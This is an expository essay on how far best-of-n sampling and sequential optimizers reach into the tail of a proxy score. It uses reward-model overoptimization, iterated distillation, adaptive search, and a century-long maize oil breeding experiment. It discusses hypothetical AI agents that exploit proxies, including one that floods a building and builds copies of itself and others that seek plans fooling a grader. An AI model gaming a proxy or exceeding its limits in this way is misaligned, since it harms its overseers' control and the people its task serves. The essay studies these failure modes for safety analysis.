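# Independent sampling and sequential optimization: how far each reaches into the tail of a proxy score

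## Best-of-n and the argument that limited search finds only moderate extremes

Optimization means searching through candidates for one that scores well. The candidates can be answers to a question, computer programs, plans, or settings of a neural network's weights. The qualities people want are often slow or difficult to measure, so they optimize a proxy score, which is easier to measure. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a typical case. Checking whether an answer is helpful or factually accurate takes a person time and care, so OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and optimizes its language models against those predictions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how good the final model is to use, and enough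 optimization against it makes the final model less useful. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation, originally from economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

How much harm this does depends partly on how extreme the winning score is, which depends on the search method. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms use what they learn about the score from earlier candidates to choose what to try next. A convenient way to estimate how extreme their solutions will be is to ignore this difference and calculate how high the best of the same number of independent draws would score. The calculation is simple, and it bears on an old argument about AI risk.

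### Edge instantiation and the bounded-search objection

The argument starts from the fear that the highest-scoring candidate will be a strange one. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), names this problem and contends that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the space of solutions, where things look weird to a human. In one of the usual examples, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. The number of smiles is largest when each smile is as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the more general point that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect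 to an extreme value.

Ambiguity alone would not produce this. A randomly chosen thing that counts as a smile might surprise Hibbard a little, but the highest-scoring one is systematically far from typical ones.

When a designer patches a flaw in an agent's instructions, the problem tends to reappear in another form. Suppose an artificial agent is told to fill a cauldron, and it floods the building because its score rises with the amount of water. The designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to carry the water. The designer then changes the score to give full marks for at least four buckets and none for less. The agent can still raise its chance of full marks from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that repeatedly refill the cauldron, in case one breaks down.

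All of these stories concern the maximum, but a real optimizer examines a finite number of candidates and rarely finds the maximum. *Edge instantiation* itself acknowledges that the problem is much less severe for weak agents, and that a system may look normal until it can search more widely. So one might object that real optimizers examine too few candidates to find the freak solutions. If a fraction $q$ of all candidates are freak solutions that outscore everything else, then $n$ independent draws include at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, which is close to $nq$ when $nq$ is small. With one freak solution per trillion candidates and a million draws, the chance is about one in a million.

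The objection seems to have no standard statement in this numerical form. The closest is probably a comment by the alignment researcher Alex Turner under his essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). The essay argues against building an AI whose sole aim is a high mark from some grader, because such an AI will look for plans that fool the grader. Commenters asked whether every planner does this to some extent. Turner answered that he usually considers "at most three plans" in a planning session, and that most of the work is in coming up with those three. He granted that even this limited search might find a plan that exploits his own judgement, and asked how large the risk was, quantitatively. Another commenter came closer to the case of trained systems, suggesting that plain reinforcement from experience is an unbounded adversarial search but a very slow one, and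 might be safe for that reason.

Besides the counting argument, Turner warned against treating reflective planning as maximization over a shorter list of plans, because an agent that knows its judgement is fallible has reason to avoid plans that exploit that fallibility.

The person he was talking to in the thread, apparently the writer Wei Dai, replied that people search very little, yet regularly fall for scams, cults and ideologies, including some they think up themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. Dangerous ideas must then be common enough for a small search to find them, and an AI as competent as a human society might have to do as much searching as that whole society. Turner said this raised his estimate of how common such ideas are. The objection is about $n$ and the reply is about $q$, but only their product matters. If one plan in a thousand were a trap, a person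 who considered three plans a day would encounter one about once a year.

A related dispute is whether a search finds overrated inputs only by chance or steers towards them. In the discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant describes an agent that plans by tree search, using one network to propose actions, another to predict their consequences, and a value network to rate the outcomes. On this account, the combined system searches for inputs that the value network overrates. A critic answers that the agent has no reason to steer towards such inputs just because they exist, since training never rewarded thoughts that led to them. Another participant quotes a claim that keeping a system out of weird states is much harder when something selects for those states "in a correlated way" than when they turn up by accident. The formula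 $nq$ applies only to the accidental case.

### How far the best of n draws reaches

Best-of-$n$ sampling, also known as rejection sampling or reranking, is an exact model of the accidental case. It draws $n$ independent candidates from a single distribution, called the base distribution, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For a language model, the base distribution is the set of answers the model gives to a prompt before any optimization, each with its probability.

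Best-of-$n$ improves answers even when $n$ is small. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than after reinforcement learning, though OpenAI notes that the best-of-64 version could also visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 clearly improved people's ratings of its answers.

Suppose that scores under the base distribution follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the mean. Write $M$ for the highest of $n$ draws $X_1,\dots,X_n$. For any positive number $t$,

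$$e^{t\,E[M]} \le E[e^{tM}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E[e^{tX_i}] = n\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality, and the middle one holds because the largest of several positive numbers is no greater than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[M] \le (\ln n)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which leaves

$$E[M] \le \sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

The expected maximum approaches this bound slowly as $n$ grows, and for practical values of $n$ it stays a few tenths of a standard deviation below it.

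| Number of draws | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

If scores are normally distributed, going from a million draws to a billion raises the expected best score by 1.2 standard deviations, and reaching ten standard deviations above the mean would take around $10^{23}$ draws. This is the most persuasive case for the bounded-search objection, because an optimizer would stall long before it reached extreme scores if it really worked this way. The best score grows faster with $n$ when the distribution has heavier tails than the normal. The paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

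The same slowness limits how useful the search is. If excellent solutions are as rare as freak ones, a search too small to find the freak solutions will also miss the excellent ones.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Standard deviations require a score with a known shape. Researchers who compare optimization methods therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new distribution makes each output than the old one did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

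$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

An output's rank $u$ is the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. Under the base distribution, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ independent ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is the average of $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ over the winners, which is $\ln n + (n-1)E[\ln u]$. For the winners $E[\ln u] = -1/n$, so the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

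This assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More draws can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely output. At $n$ = 60,000, this is less than 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a trillion, which is possible for a paragraph of free text but not for a yes-or-no answer.

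That value of $n$ comes from OpenAI's 2022 post, which used it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically push a policy about 10 nats from where it started before the true objective began to fall. Getting equally far with best-of-n requires $\ln n - 1 \approx 10$, so $n \approx e^{11}$, or about 60,000 draws. Each further nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, so reaching 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion. OpenAI already hoped in 2022 to go well beyond 10 nats.

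Best-of-n would have to draw 60,000 answers to every new question. Reinforcement learning does its optimization once, during training, and afterwards the model draws only one answer per question. We therefore can't infer from the 60,000 figure how many outputs the training run scored, or whether it scored fewer than 60,000.

Two methods that use the same number of nats can also reach different scores. OpenAI found that at small divergences best-of-n raises the score more per nat than reinforcement learning does, and KL divergence also includes changes in a model's output that are unrelated to the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied both methods using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on its labels and tracked the gold score as they optimized against the proxy.

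Best-of-n is convenient to study because one batch of samples can be used to estimate results for many values of $n$. Suppose we draw $N$ outputs and rank them by proxy score from worst (rank 1) to best (rank $N$). The output at rank $k$ has the highest proxy score in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible subsets of size $n$. Weighting each output's true score by that fraction and summing gives an estimate of the average true score under best-of-n. This works for every $n$ up to $N$ without further sampling.

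### The equivalent number of draws

For comparing a particular result with independent sampling, it is more direct to ask how rare its score is under the base distribution. That rarity is the tail reach of the search. If a single base draw scores at least $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the equivalent number of draws for a result with score $s$ is

$$N_{\mathrm{eq}} = \frac{1}{p(s)}.$$

OpenAI points out that if one samples repeatedly and takes the first output that falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. For the set of outputs that score at least $s$, this is $\ln N_{\mathrm{eq}}$ nats, the same unit as in the previous comparison.

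An optimizer might score 10,000 candidates and end with one that lies six standard deviations above the base mean of a normally distributed score. A single base draw scores at least that high with probability about $9.9\times10^{-10}$, so the equivalent number of independent draws is about one billion, or 20.7 nats. That is about 100,000 times as many evaluations as the optimizer used. With the same 10,000 evaluations, independent sampling would reach about 3.9 standard deviations on average.

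A ratio slightly above one would mean little, because the result of best-of-n varies by chance: in half of all runs, the winner's equivalent number of draws exceeds about $1.44n$. The shape of the tail is a larger source of uncertainty. Ten thousand samples are too few to measure how often a one-in-a-billion score occurs, so the calculation assumes that scores still follow the normal curve six standard deviations from the mean. If the tail were heavier, the same score would be less rare and the equivalent number of draws smaller.

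### Where the independent model stops applying

The best-of-n estimate assumes that all candidates are drawn independently and from the same distribution. Repeatedly sampling a language model with frozen weights on the same prompt satisfies both assumptions.

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution it samples from. In each round the policy makes a batch of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) and is then updated before the next round. Rollouts within a round can still be independent, but rollouts from different rounds are not, because the earlier scores helped to shape the later policy. Evolutionary algorithms violate the assumptions of independence and a fixed distribution in much the same way, and siblings also resemble each other because they share parents. Gradient descent is hardly sampling at all, since each candidate is the previous one plus a small step in the direction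 that improves the score. It has no fixed distribution, and neighbouring candidates are nearly identical. When a language model revises its own last answer, its weights stay the same, but its attempts are not independent, and the distribution of the next attempt shifts with the text being revised.

Dependence between candidates does not always help a search reach higher scores. With 1,000 independent draws from a fixed normal distribution, the expected best score is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If every pair of draws has a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if they all descended from one starting point, the expected best falls to 2.3, which fewer than 60 independent draws would match. Dependence helps only if the scores of earlier candidates influence where later ones come from, and the search keeps producing candidates that differ enough for selection to have an effect.

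## What happens when selection is repeated

The simplest search that uses its own results repeats best-of-n. It draws n candidates, keeps the best, shifts its sampling distribution toward that candidate, and draws again. If each round multiplied the number of independent draws needed to match the search's best score, a hundred evaluations could do as well as billions of independent draws. This sometimes happens, but the search can also stall at a lower score than independent sampling would have reached with the same number of evaluations.

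### Best-of-n applied to its own output

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model so that a single answer from it has the same distribution as the best of n answers from the original model. This avoids generating n answers every time a user asks a question. Training a model to reproduce the output of a slower procedure is called distillation. Developers can then apply best-of-n to the new model and distill again.

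The effect of doing so is easiest to see in terms of the rank $u$, the share of base outputs that score lower. The winner of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. If winners of this kind now serve as the candidates, the best of $n$ of them has a rank below $u$ with probability $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. That is the distribution of the best of $n^2$ draws from the original model. After $M$ rounds the probability is

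$$u^{\,n^M},$$

so $M$ exact rounds of best-of-n equal a single best-of-$n^M$. The KL divergence from the base is then roughly $M\ln n - 1$ nats, and grows by the same amount with each round. Sixteen rounds with $n=2$ match the best of 65,536 draws, which is close to the 60,000 that OpenAI equated with 10 nats.

Sessa and colleagues recommend many rounds with a small $n$ over one round with a large one. Best-of-n weights an output by its rank, the fraction of the base model's answers it beats, raised to the power $n-1$. When $n$ is large, a small error in the estimated rank therefore becomes a large error in the weight. In their summarization experiments, they estimated ranks from 16 samples per prompt. An answer that beats all 16 gets an estimated rank of 1, whether one base answer in twenty would beat it or one in a million. Repetition helps because the next round ranks answers against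 the improved model, so answers that all ranked in the top hundredth against the old model spread across the full range of ranks.

$M$ rounds of best-of-$n$ with perfect distillation have the same effect as best-of-$n^M$, but they can require far fewer scored answers. Without distillation, ten nested rounds of best-of-10 would require the full $10^{10}$ draws from the original model, because each round's winner must be chosen from ten winners of the previous round. A model distilled from the ninth round can produce a ninth-round winner by generating a single answer. If 1,000 scored answers were enough to distil each round, ten rounds would require 10,000 evaluations.

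But 1,000 answers can't reach far enough into the tail for a perfect distillation. If scores were normal, the best of them would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and reweighting the same 1,000 answers any number of times can only concentrate probability on that one. To go further, the model has to raise the probability of answers better than any it has yet produced. The identity assumes that it can, but this only happens if the model learns something that good answers have in common and that still distinguishes better from worse further out in the tail.

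*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeating best-of-n exactly converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, provided the original model gives every possible answer a positive probability. Language models formally meet this condition, since they give almost any string some tiny probability. In practice, though, an answer with a probability of $10^{-100}$ will never appear in a sample, so no sample can reveal whether distillation has raised its probability by the right factor. Yang and colleagues also call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice", because each round has to collect several samples per prompt.

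Gains can still compound across rounds when distillation is imperfect. If each of ten rounds multiplied the equivalent number of draws by about 3.2 instead of 10, the result would match a best-of-100,000 instead of a best-of-10,000,000,000. That is 100,000 times fewer draws, but the score would fall only from about 6.4 standard deviations to 4.4. Distillation that fails systematically in the tail does much more damage.

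### Three searches on a normal score

Suppose again that base scores are normal and measured in base standard deviations from the base mean. Three searches each run for ten rounds and differ only in what they draw from after each selection.

In an ideal search, each round trains the model to reproduce exactly the distribution of the best of 10 samples from the current model. After ten rounds, one sample is equivalent to the best of $10^{10}$ independent draws from the original model, which has an expected score of 6.4 if scores are standard normal.

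A re-centring search draws ten candidates around a centre, moves the centre to the best of them, and repeats with the same spread. The best of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the centre on average, so after ten rounds the winner is about 15.4 standard deviations above the starting centre. The best of 100 independent draws, the same number of candidates, reaches only 2.5 on average. Independent sampling would need about $10^{53}$ draws to reach 15.4.

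A refitting search keeps the top 10% of its candidates in each round, computes their mean and standard deviation, and draws the next round from a normal distribution with those values. This is the basic form of the cross-entropy method, a widely used optimizer. The top tenth of a normal distribution has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the old centre, but its own standard deviation is only 0.411 of the old one. The second step is therefore 0.411 times as long as the first, the third 0.411 times as long as the second, and the centre approaches

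$$\frac{1.755}{1-0.411} \approx 2.98.$$

| Rounds | Exact conditioning (expected winner) | Re-centring, constant spread (expected winner) | Refitting to the top 10% (new centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 15.4 | 3.0 |

With 100 candidates per round, the refitting search uses 1,000 evaluations to reach a score that about one base draw in 700 would exceed. The best of 1,000 independent draws would be expected to score 3.2. The refitting search therefore does slightly worse than independent sampling, even though it adapts in every round and uses all its earlier results.

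The refitting search falls behind the exact search because it fits a normal curve to the candidates it keeps, not because of how it selects them. If both keep the top 10% in each round, then after three rounds the exact search holds the top thousandth of the base distribution, with a mean of 3.4, while the refitting search has a mean of 2.8. The top tenth of a normal distribution is lopsided, with most candidates just above the cutoff and a long thin tail on the right. The fitted normal curve is symmetrical and narrow, so it leaves out most of that tail, and each round repeats the error on what remains.

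If the refitting search restored its original spread after each round, it would advance 1.755 standard deviations every time and reach about 17.5 after ten. It lacks fresh variation, meaning new differences among candidates that appear after selection has removed the old ones. Mutation and recombination (the shuffling of genes between parents) supply this variation in living things, and practical versions of the cross-entropy method often widen the distribution artificially for the same reason. In evolutionary searches that ask a language model to rewrite the best programs found so far, the model supplies it. Reinforcement learning can lose variation by making a model's answers more and more alike, which researchers call entropy collapse.

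The 15.4 in the table depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the score stays linear, so that a step from 12 to 13 standard deviations is as easy to find as a step from 0 to 1. No bounded score can stay linear for long. The second is that the next centre inherits the winner's whole advantage. A measured score usually includes some luck, such as a lenient grader or a good growing season, which doesn't carry over. If only a tenth of each winner's lead passed to the next centre, the tenth winner would score about 2.9, barely more than the best of 100 independent draws.

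Where both assumptions hold, small rounds are best. Fifty rounds of two candidates also use 100 evaluations and would reach about 28 standard deviations. Each round adds only 0.56, but there are fifty rounds instead of ten.

### Pure adaptive search

Operations researchers have a cleaner way to measure how much a search could gain from using its earlier results. In 1992 Zabinsky and Smith analysed an idealized algorithm called pure adaptive search. It draws each new candidate from the part of the base distribution that beats the best score so far, so every draw is an improvement.

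Let $p_k$ be the probability that a single base draw beats the best score after $k$ steps. The next improving draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that remaining fraction, so

$$p_{k+1} = U\,p_k,$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of $\ln(1/U)$ is 1. Each improving draw thus adds one nat on average to the rarity of the best score, and reaching a region of probability $p$ takes about

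$$1+\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

draws. Independent search needs $1/p$. For a region that holds one candidate in ten billion, the two numbers are 24 and 10,000,000,000.

This also explains why the expected time of pure adaptive search grows only linearly with the number of dimensions under certain conditions. Suppose a good region spans a tenth of the range in each of $d$ dimensions. Its probability under uniform sampling is $10^{-d}$, and the natural logarithm of $10^{d}$ is about $2.3d$. In 100 dimensions, pure adaptive search would need about 231 draws on average.

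Nobody can run the algorithm in general. *Hesitant Adaptive Search with Estimation and Quantile Adaptive Search for Global Optimization* (Linz and Zabinsky, 2022) describes it as a framework for analysis, because drawing from the improving region is impractical. The obvious way to get such a draw is to sample from the base distribution and discard everything that fails to beat the record, but this is independent search again. The next improvement takes $1/p_k$ draws on average, and the last few improvements take almost all of the draws.

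A more realistic version, hesitant adaptive search, succeeds in improving only with some probability $b$ at each attempt, and otherwise stays where it is. Let $u$ be the fraction of base draws that would beat the current record, and let $b(u)$ be the chance of an improvement at that point. The bound that Linz and Zabinsky give on the expected number of attempts can then be written, for a continuous score, as

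$$E[N] \le 1+\int_{p}^{1}\frac{du}{b(u)\,u}.$$

Setting $b=1$ gives pure adaptive search. Setting $b(u)=u$ makes the search exactly as likely to improve as a random draw, and the right-hand side becomes $1/p$. Real searches lie somewhere between these two cases, and the table shows how much the result depends on where they lie.

| Chance that an attempt improves on the record | Expected attempts to reach a one-in-ten-billion score |
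|---|---|
| Always 1 | 24 |
| Always 1 in 100 | 2,300 |
| Square root of the random chance, $\sqrt{u}$ | 200,000 |
| The same as a random draw, $u$ | 10,000,000,000 |

A search that fails to improve on its best score 99 times out of 100 still does extremely well if that failure rate doesn't climb as the score rises. A high failure rate often matters much less than a rising one. The number of improvements so far is therefore poor evidence of how far a search can reach, unless one also knows how long the most recent ones took.

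When each evaluation gives only a noisy estimate of the score, a search needs more evaluations because it must repeat measurements to confirm an improvement. Even so, Linz and Zabinsky derive an upper bound on the total number of evaluations that, under certain conditions, grows only with the cube of the dimension. Their analysis also suggests that a search should favor evaluating new candidates over measuring old ones very precisely.

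Sequential search can reach further than pure adaptive search, whose draws still come from the base distribution and, in a normal tail, cluster just above the record. A hundred of these draws reach about 13.9 standard deviations. With the same number of evaluations, the re-centring search reached 15.4, and 28 when it used pairs, because it moves its whole sampling distribution as it advances. Those results depend on the assumption that the score is just as easy to improve at each new centre.

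### A century of selection for oil in maize

A breeding experiment in Illinois has followed a procedure close to the re-centring search since 1896, when Cyril Hopkins began testing whether breeding could change the chemical composition of maize. Hopkins started with 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White, which averaged 4.70% oil (Winter, 1929, *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition*). For the high-oil strain, he planted the 24 with the most oil, which averaged 5.33%. His successors repeated the procedure every generation. They analysed 120 ears per strain in each generation until the 28th and 60 after that, and, with minor exceptions early on, kept the best 20% for seed (Leng, 1961, *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*).

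*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that the high-oil strain averaged 22.4% oil by generation 100. That is 17.7 percentage points more than the starting variety.

Two sets of figures put the standard deviation of oil content among the original ears at about 0.4 percentage points. Dudley gives the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains at generation 61 as 14.06 percentage points, or 34 times the original standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Winter's 24 selected ears were the top 15% of the founding stock and averaged 0.63 points above the mean of all 163 ears. The top 15% of a normal distribution averages about 1.56 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a standard deviation of 0.40 points. At 0.41 points per standard deviation, the high-oil strain moved about 43 standard deviations in 100 generations.

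If the breeders kept to 60 ears in each of the later generations, they analysed roughly 7,700 ears of this strain in all. The best of 7,700 independent draws from the original variety would have an expected oil content of about 6.3%, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing this with the selected strain's 22.4% if anything favours independent sampling, because 22.4% is the average of the whole strain rather than the value of its best ear.

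Selection also needed fewer ears per standard deviation of gain late in the experiment than early on. Dudley gives the gain as 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 over generations 59 to 100. At 120 ears per generation early on and 60 later, that is somewhat over 200 ears per standard deviation near the start and about 150 near the end. With independent draws from a normal distribution, by contrast, moving from four standard deviations to five multiplies the required number of draws by about 110.

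The normal curve can't give a useful estimate of the equivalent number of draws for 43 standard deviations, which it would put above $10^{400}$, because nobody can know the distribution's shape so far beyond any ear ever observed. A better estimate comes from genetics. From the first 76 generations, Dudley estimated that the high-oil and low-oil strains differed in 54 effective genetic factors, and that the version favouring high oil had a frequency of about 0.25 in Burr's White. If we assume for simplicity that the factors are independent, a plant of the original variety would carry two favourable copies of a given factor with probability 1/16, and of all 54 with probability $(1/16)^{54}$, or about $10^{-65}$. The variety contained all the favourable versions, but no farmer could have found a plant with two copies of each by looking. Selection made each favourable version more common, and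 crossing brought them together over many generations.

The variation also lasted because many genetic factors each had a small effect. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* cites an analysis that found at least 50 locations in the genome behind the difference in oil content, none accounting for more than 2% of it. If only a few genes had been involved, selection would soon have made the best version of each universal, and progress would have stopped.

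Winter found that the standard deviation of oil content in the high-oil strain rose by 51% between 1896 and 1924, even though every ear in the strain by then descended, on the mother's side, from the same one of the original 163. Dudley reports no significant change in the strain's genetic variance between generations 69 and 98. The refitting search, by contrast, would have lost more than half of its spread in one round.

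Geneticists still disagree about how much of this variation was there at the start. Some consider mutation necessary to explain the results. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes a similar experiment on the weight of flour-beetle pupae, in which new mutations best explained why variation persisted through 130 generations. Another possible source is epistasis, in which one gene's effect depends on other genes. As selection changes the genetic background, a gene that used to make no difference can begin to matter. Dudley cites work on broiler chickens in which a seemingly minor gene region had a major effect in one background and none in another. If this is common, selection creates some of the variation it later acts on.

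The strain still gained only about a third as much as the ideal re-centring search would have. The top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so 100 generations with full inheritance and a constant spread would have gained 140 standard deviations. The actual gain was smaller because an ear's oil content depends partly on its environment and on combinations of genes that its offspring don't inherit together.

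Researchers also couldn't predict how far selection would go. After ten generations, a researcher named East fitted curves that levelled off and concluded that all four strains would soon stabilize. Leng checked 12 such extrapolations, made by East and others at different stages, and found that only two or perhaps three matched later results. Some had predicted a halt when progress continued, and others had predicted continued progress when it slowed. Leng did no better with the standard formula, which multiplies selection intensity, spread and heritability. Of 24 forecasts for the following ten generations, 14 were significantly too high, 5 were too low and 5 were reasonably accurate.

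In the low-oil strain, the score has a floor. Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. The ear with the least oil on record when Winter wrote had 0.69%, and four fifths of its kernels had no germ, so breeders couldn't grow plants from them. According to Dudley, the strain made no further progress after generation 76.

Selecting for one trait also changed others. Between generations 65 and 100, the high-oil strain's oil content rose from 16.1% to 22.4%, while its starch content fell from 43.5% to 33.6%.

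Independent sampling still has one advantage, speed, that a count of ears doesn't show. A breeder with enough land could grow and test 7,700 ears in a single season, whereas the Illinois breeders needed a century because they had to finish each generation before starting the next.

### Scores that guide the search and scores that don't

Maize oil is a favourable case for repeated selection because a plant with a few more of the right genes has a little more oil. Computer scientists study the same property in a setting simple enough to calculate by hand, a string of $L$ zeros and ones whose score is the number of ones.

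A random string has all ones with probability $2^{-L}$, so independent sampling needs $2^L$ draws on average to find it. A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps a single string. At each step it makes a copy in which each bit flips with probability $1/L$, and it replaces the original if the copy scores at least as high. When $k$ zeros remain, the copy is an improvement whenever exactly one of those zeros flips and nothing else does. The chance of this is at least $k/(eL)$, where $e \approx 2.72$. The expected wait is therefore at most $eL/k$ steps, and adding up the waits from $k=L$ down to $k=1$ gives

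$$eL\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1L\right),$$

which grows like $L\log L$.

For a string of 100 bits, the sum comes to about 1,400 steps. Independent sampling would need $2^{100}$ draws, or about $10^{30}$. In 1,400 draws, the best string would typically have 66 or 67 ones.

The normal approximation is also misleading here. Random strings of 100 bits average 50 ones with a standard deviation of 5, so the perfect string is ten standard deviations above the mean. If the distribution were normal, reaching that score would take around $10^{23}$ draws. This estimate is too low by a factor of about ten million, because the true distribution has a thinner tail.

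In the terms of hesitant adaptive search, the algorithm succeeds because its chance of improving falls slowly. At the last step, with one zero left, that chance is still about 1 in 270, whereas a random draw would succeed once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The algorithm finds improvements by staying close to a string that is already good, which works because good strings have better neighbours.

Now suppose that one string, equally likely to be any of the $2^L$, scores 1 and every other string scores 0. A search that has tested $t$ different strings has found the target with probability $t/2^L$, however it chose them, because a score of 0 rules out only the string tested. The best possible search never repeats a string and needs about half of $2^L$ evaluations on average, compared with $2^L$ for independent draws. The evolutionary algorithm doesn't reliably achieve even this saving, because its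 small mutations often produce strings it has already tested. With 100 bits and 1,400 evaluations, either kind of search succeeds with probability about $10^{-27}$.

Sequential search can also do far worse than independent sampling. Suppose the score is again the number of ones, except that the string of all zeros gets the highest score, $L+1$. The evolutionary algorithm will almost certainly climb to all ones. From there it can improve only by flipping every bit at once, which has probability $L^{-L}$ at each step. For 100 bits, this takes an expected $10^{200}$ steps, while independent sampling would need about $10^{30}$ draws to find the all-zeros string.

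These examples matter for the bounded-search objection, which relies on multiplying the number of candidates by the fraction that are freak solutions. That calculation is still roughly right for a sequential search if the freak solutions are isolated, with no rise in score leading towards them, but it is badly wrong if the score rises along the way. In most of the standard stories, the score does rise. Adding more water to the cauldron always earned the agent a higher score, and an agent maximizing the number of smiles can fit in more by making each one slightly smaller. A classifier trained on photographs of people might complicate Hibbard's case, since it could reject faces that are somewhat too small and accept molecular ones only by accident. A search that moves in small steps would then be unlikely to cross the stretch of low scores between ordinary smiles and molecular ones.

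## How much a gradient tells the search

In the searches described so far, each evaluation gives one number, the candidate's score. The maize breeders learned how much oil an ear contained, but nothing about which genes to change. When the score is a smooth function of numerical settings, such as the weights of a neural network, a computer can also calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each setting.

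Write the settings as a vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries and the score as $f(\theta)$. The partial derivative with respect to one setting is the rate at which the score rises when that setting increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient $g$ is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives. For a short step $\delta$,

$$f(\theta+\delta) \approx f(\theta) + g\cdot\delta,$$

and among all short steps of the same length, the one along $g$ raises the score most. Gradient ascent takes this step, recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats. Gradient descent is the same procedure for something one wants to reduce, such as a network's error on its training data.

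### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to measure a gradient is to nudge each of the $d$ settings in turn and see how the score changes. This takes $d+1$ evaluations, a serious limitation in high dimensions, as Jordana, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*. A model with eight billion weights would need about eight billion evaluations per step.

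Reverse-mode differentiation, called backpropagation in neural networks, gets all $d$ derivatives with far less computation. Take the score $s=(ab+c)^2$ with $a=2$, $b=3$ and $c=1$. The computer first works forwards, storing the intermediate results $ab=6$, $ab+c=7$ and $s=49$. It then works backwards. The derivative of $s$ with respect to the sum $ab+c$ is $2\times7=14$. Since $ab$ and $c$ are simply added, the derivative with respect to each is also 14. The derivative with respect to $a$ is then $14b=42$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $14a=28$. One backward sweep produces all three derivatives and handles each operation only once. Working forwards would require a separate sweep for each input, because each sweep follows the influence of one input. A single backward sweep is enough here because the score is a single output.

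Computing a function's derivatives takes computation comparable to evaluating the function, according to the survey *Derivative-Free Optimization Methods* by Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019). Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying inputs by matrices of weights. The forward pass does one multiplication per layer. The backward pass does two, one for the derivatives with respect to the weights and one for the derivatives with respect to the inputs, which are used in the previous layer's backward step. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, use the standard estimate of $2PL$ arithmetic operations forwards and $4PL$ backwards for a model with $P$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens. Evaluating the function and its gradient therefore takes about three times as many operations as evaluating the function alone, however many weights there are. It also takes more memory,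 because the intermediate results have to be kept for the backward pass.

### A random step against a gradient step

Suppose a search takes a step of length 1 in a random direction $u$. If $c$ is the component of $u$ along the gradient $g$, the step changes the score by $c\,|g|$, while a gradient step of the same length raises it by $|g|$. The squares of the $d$ components of $u$ add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so the average of $c^2$ is $1/d$. The typical size of $c$ is therefore $1/\sqrt d$, and half the time $c$ is negative and the step lowers the score. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical random step changes the score by about 3% as much as the gradient step does.

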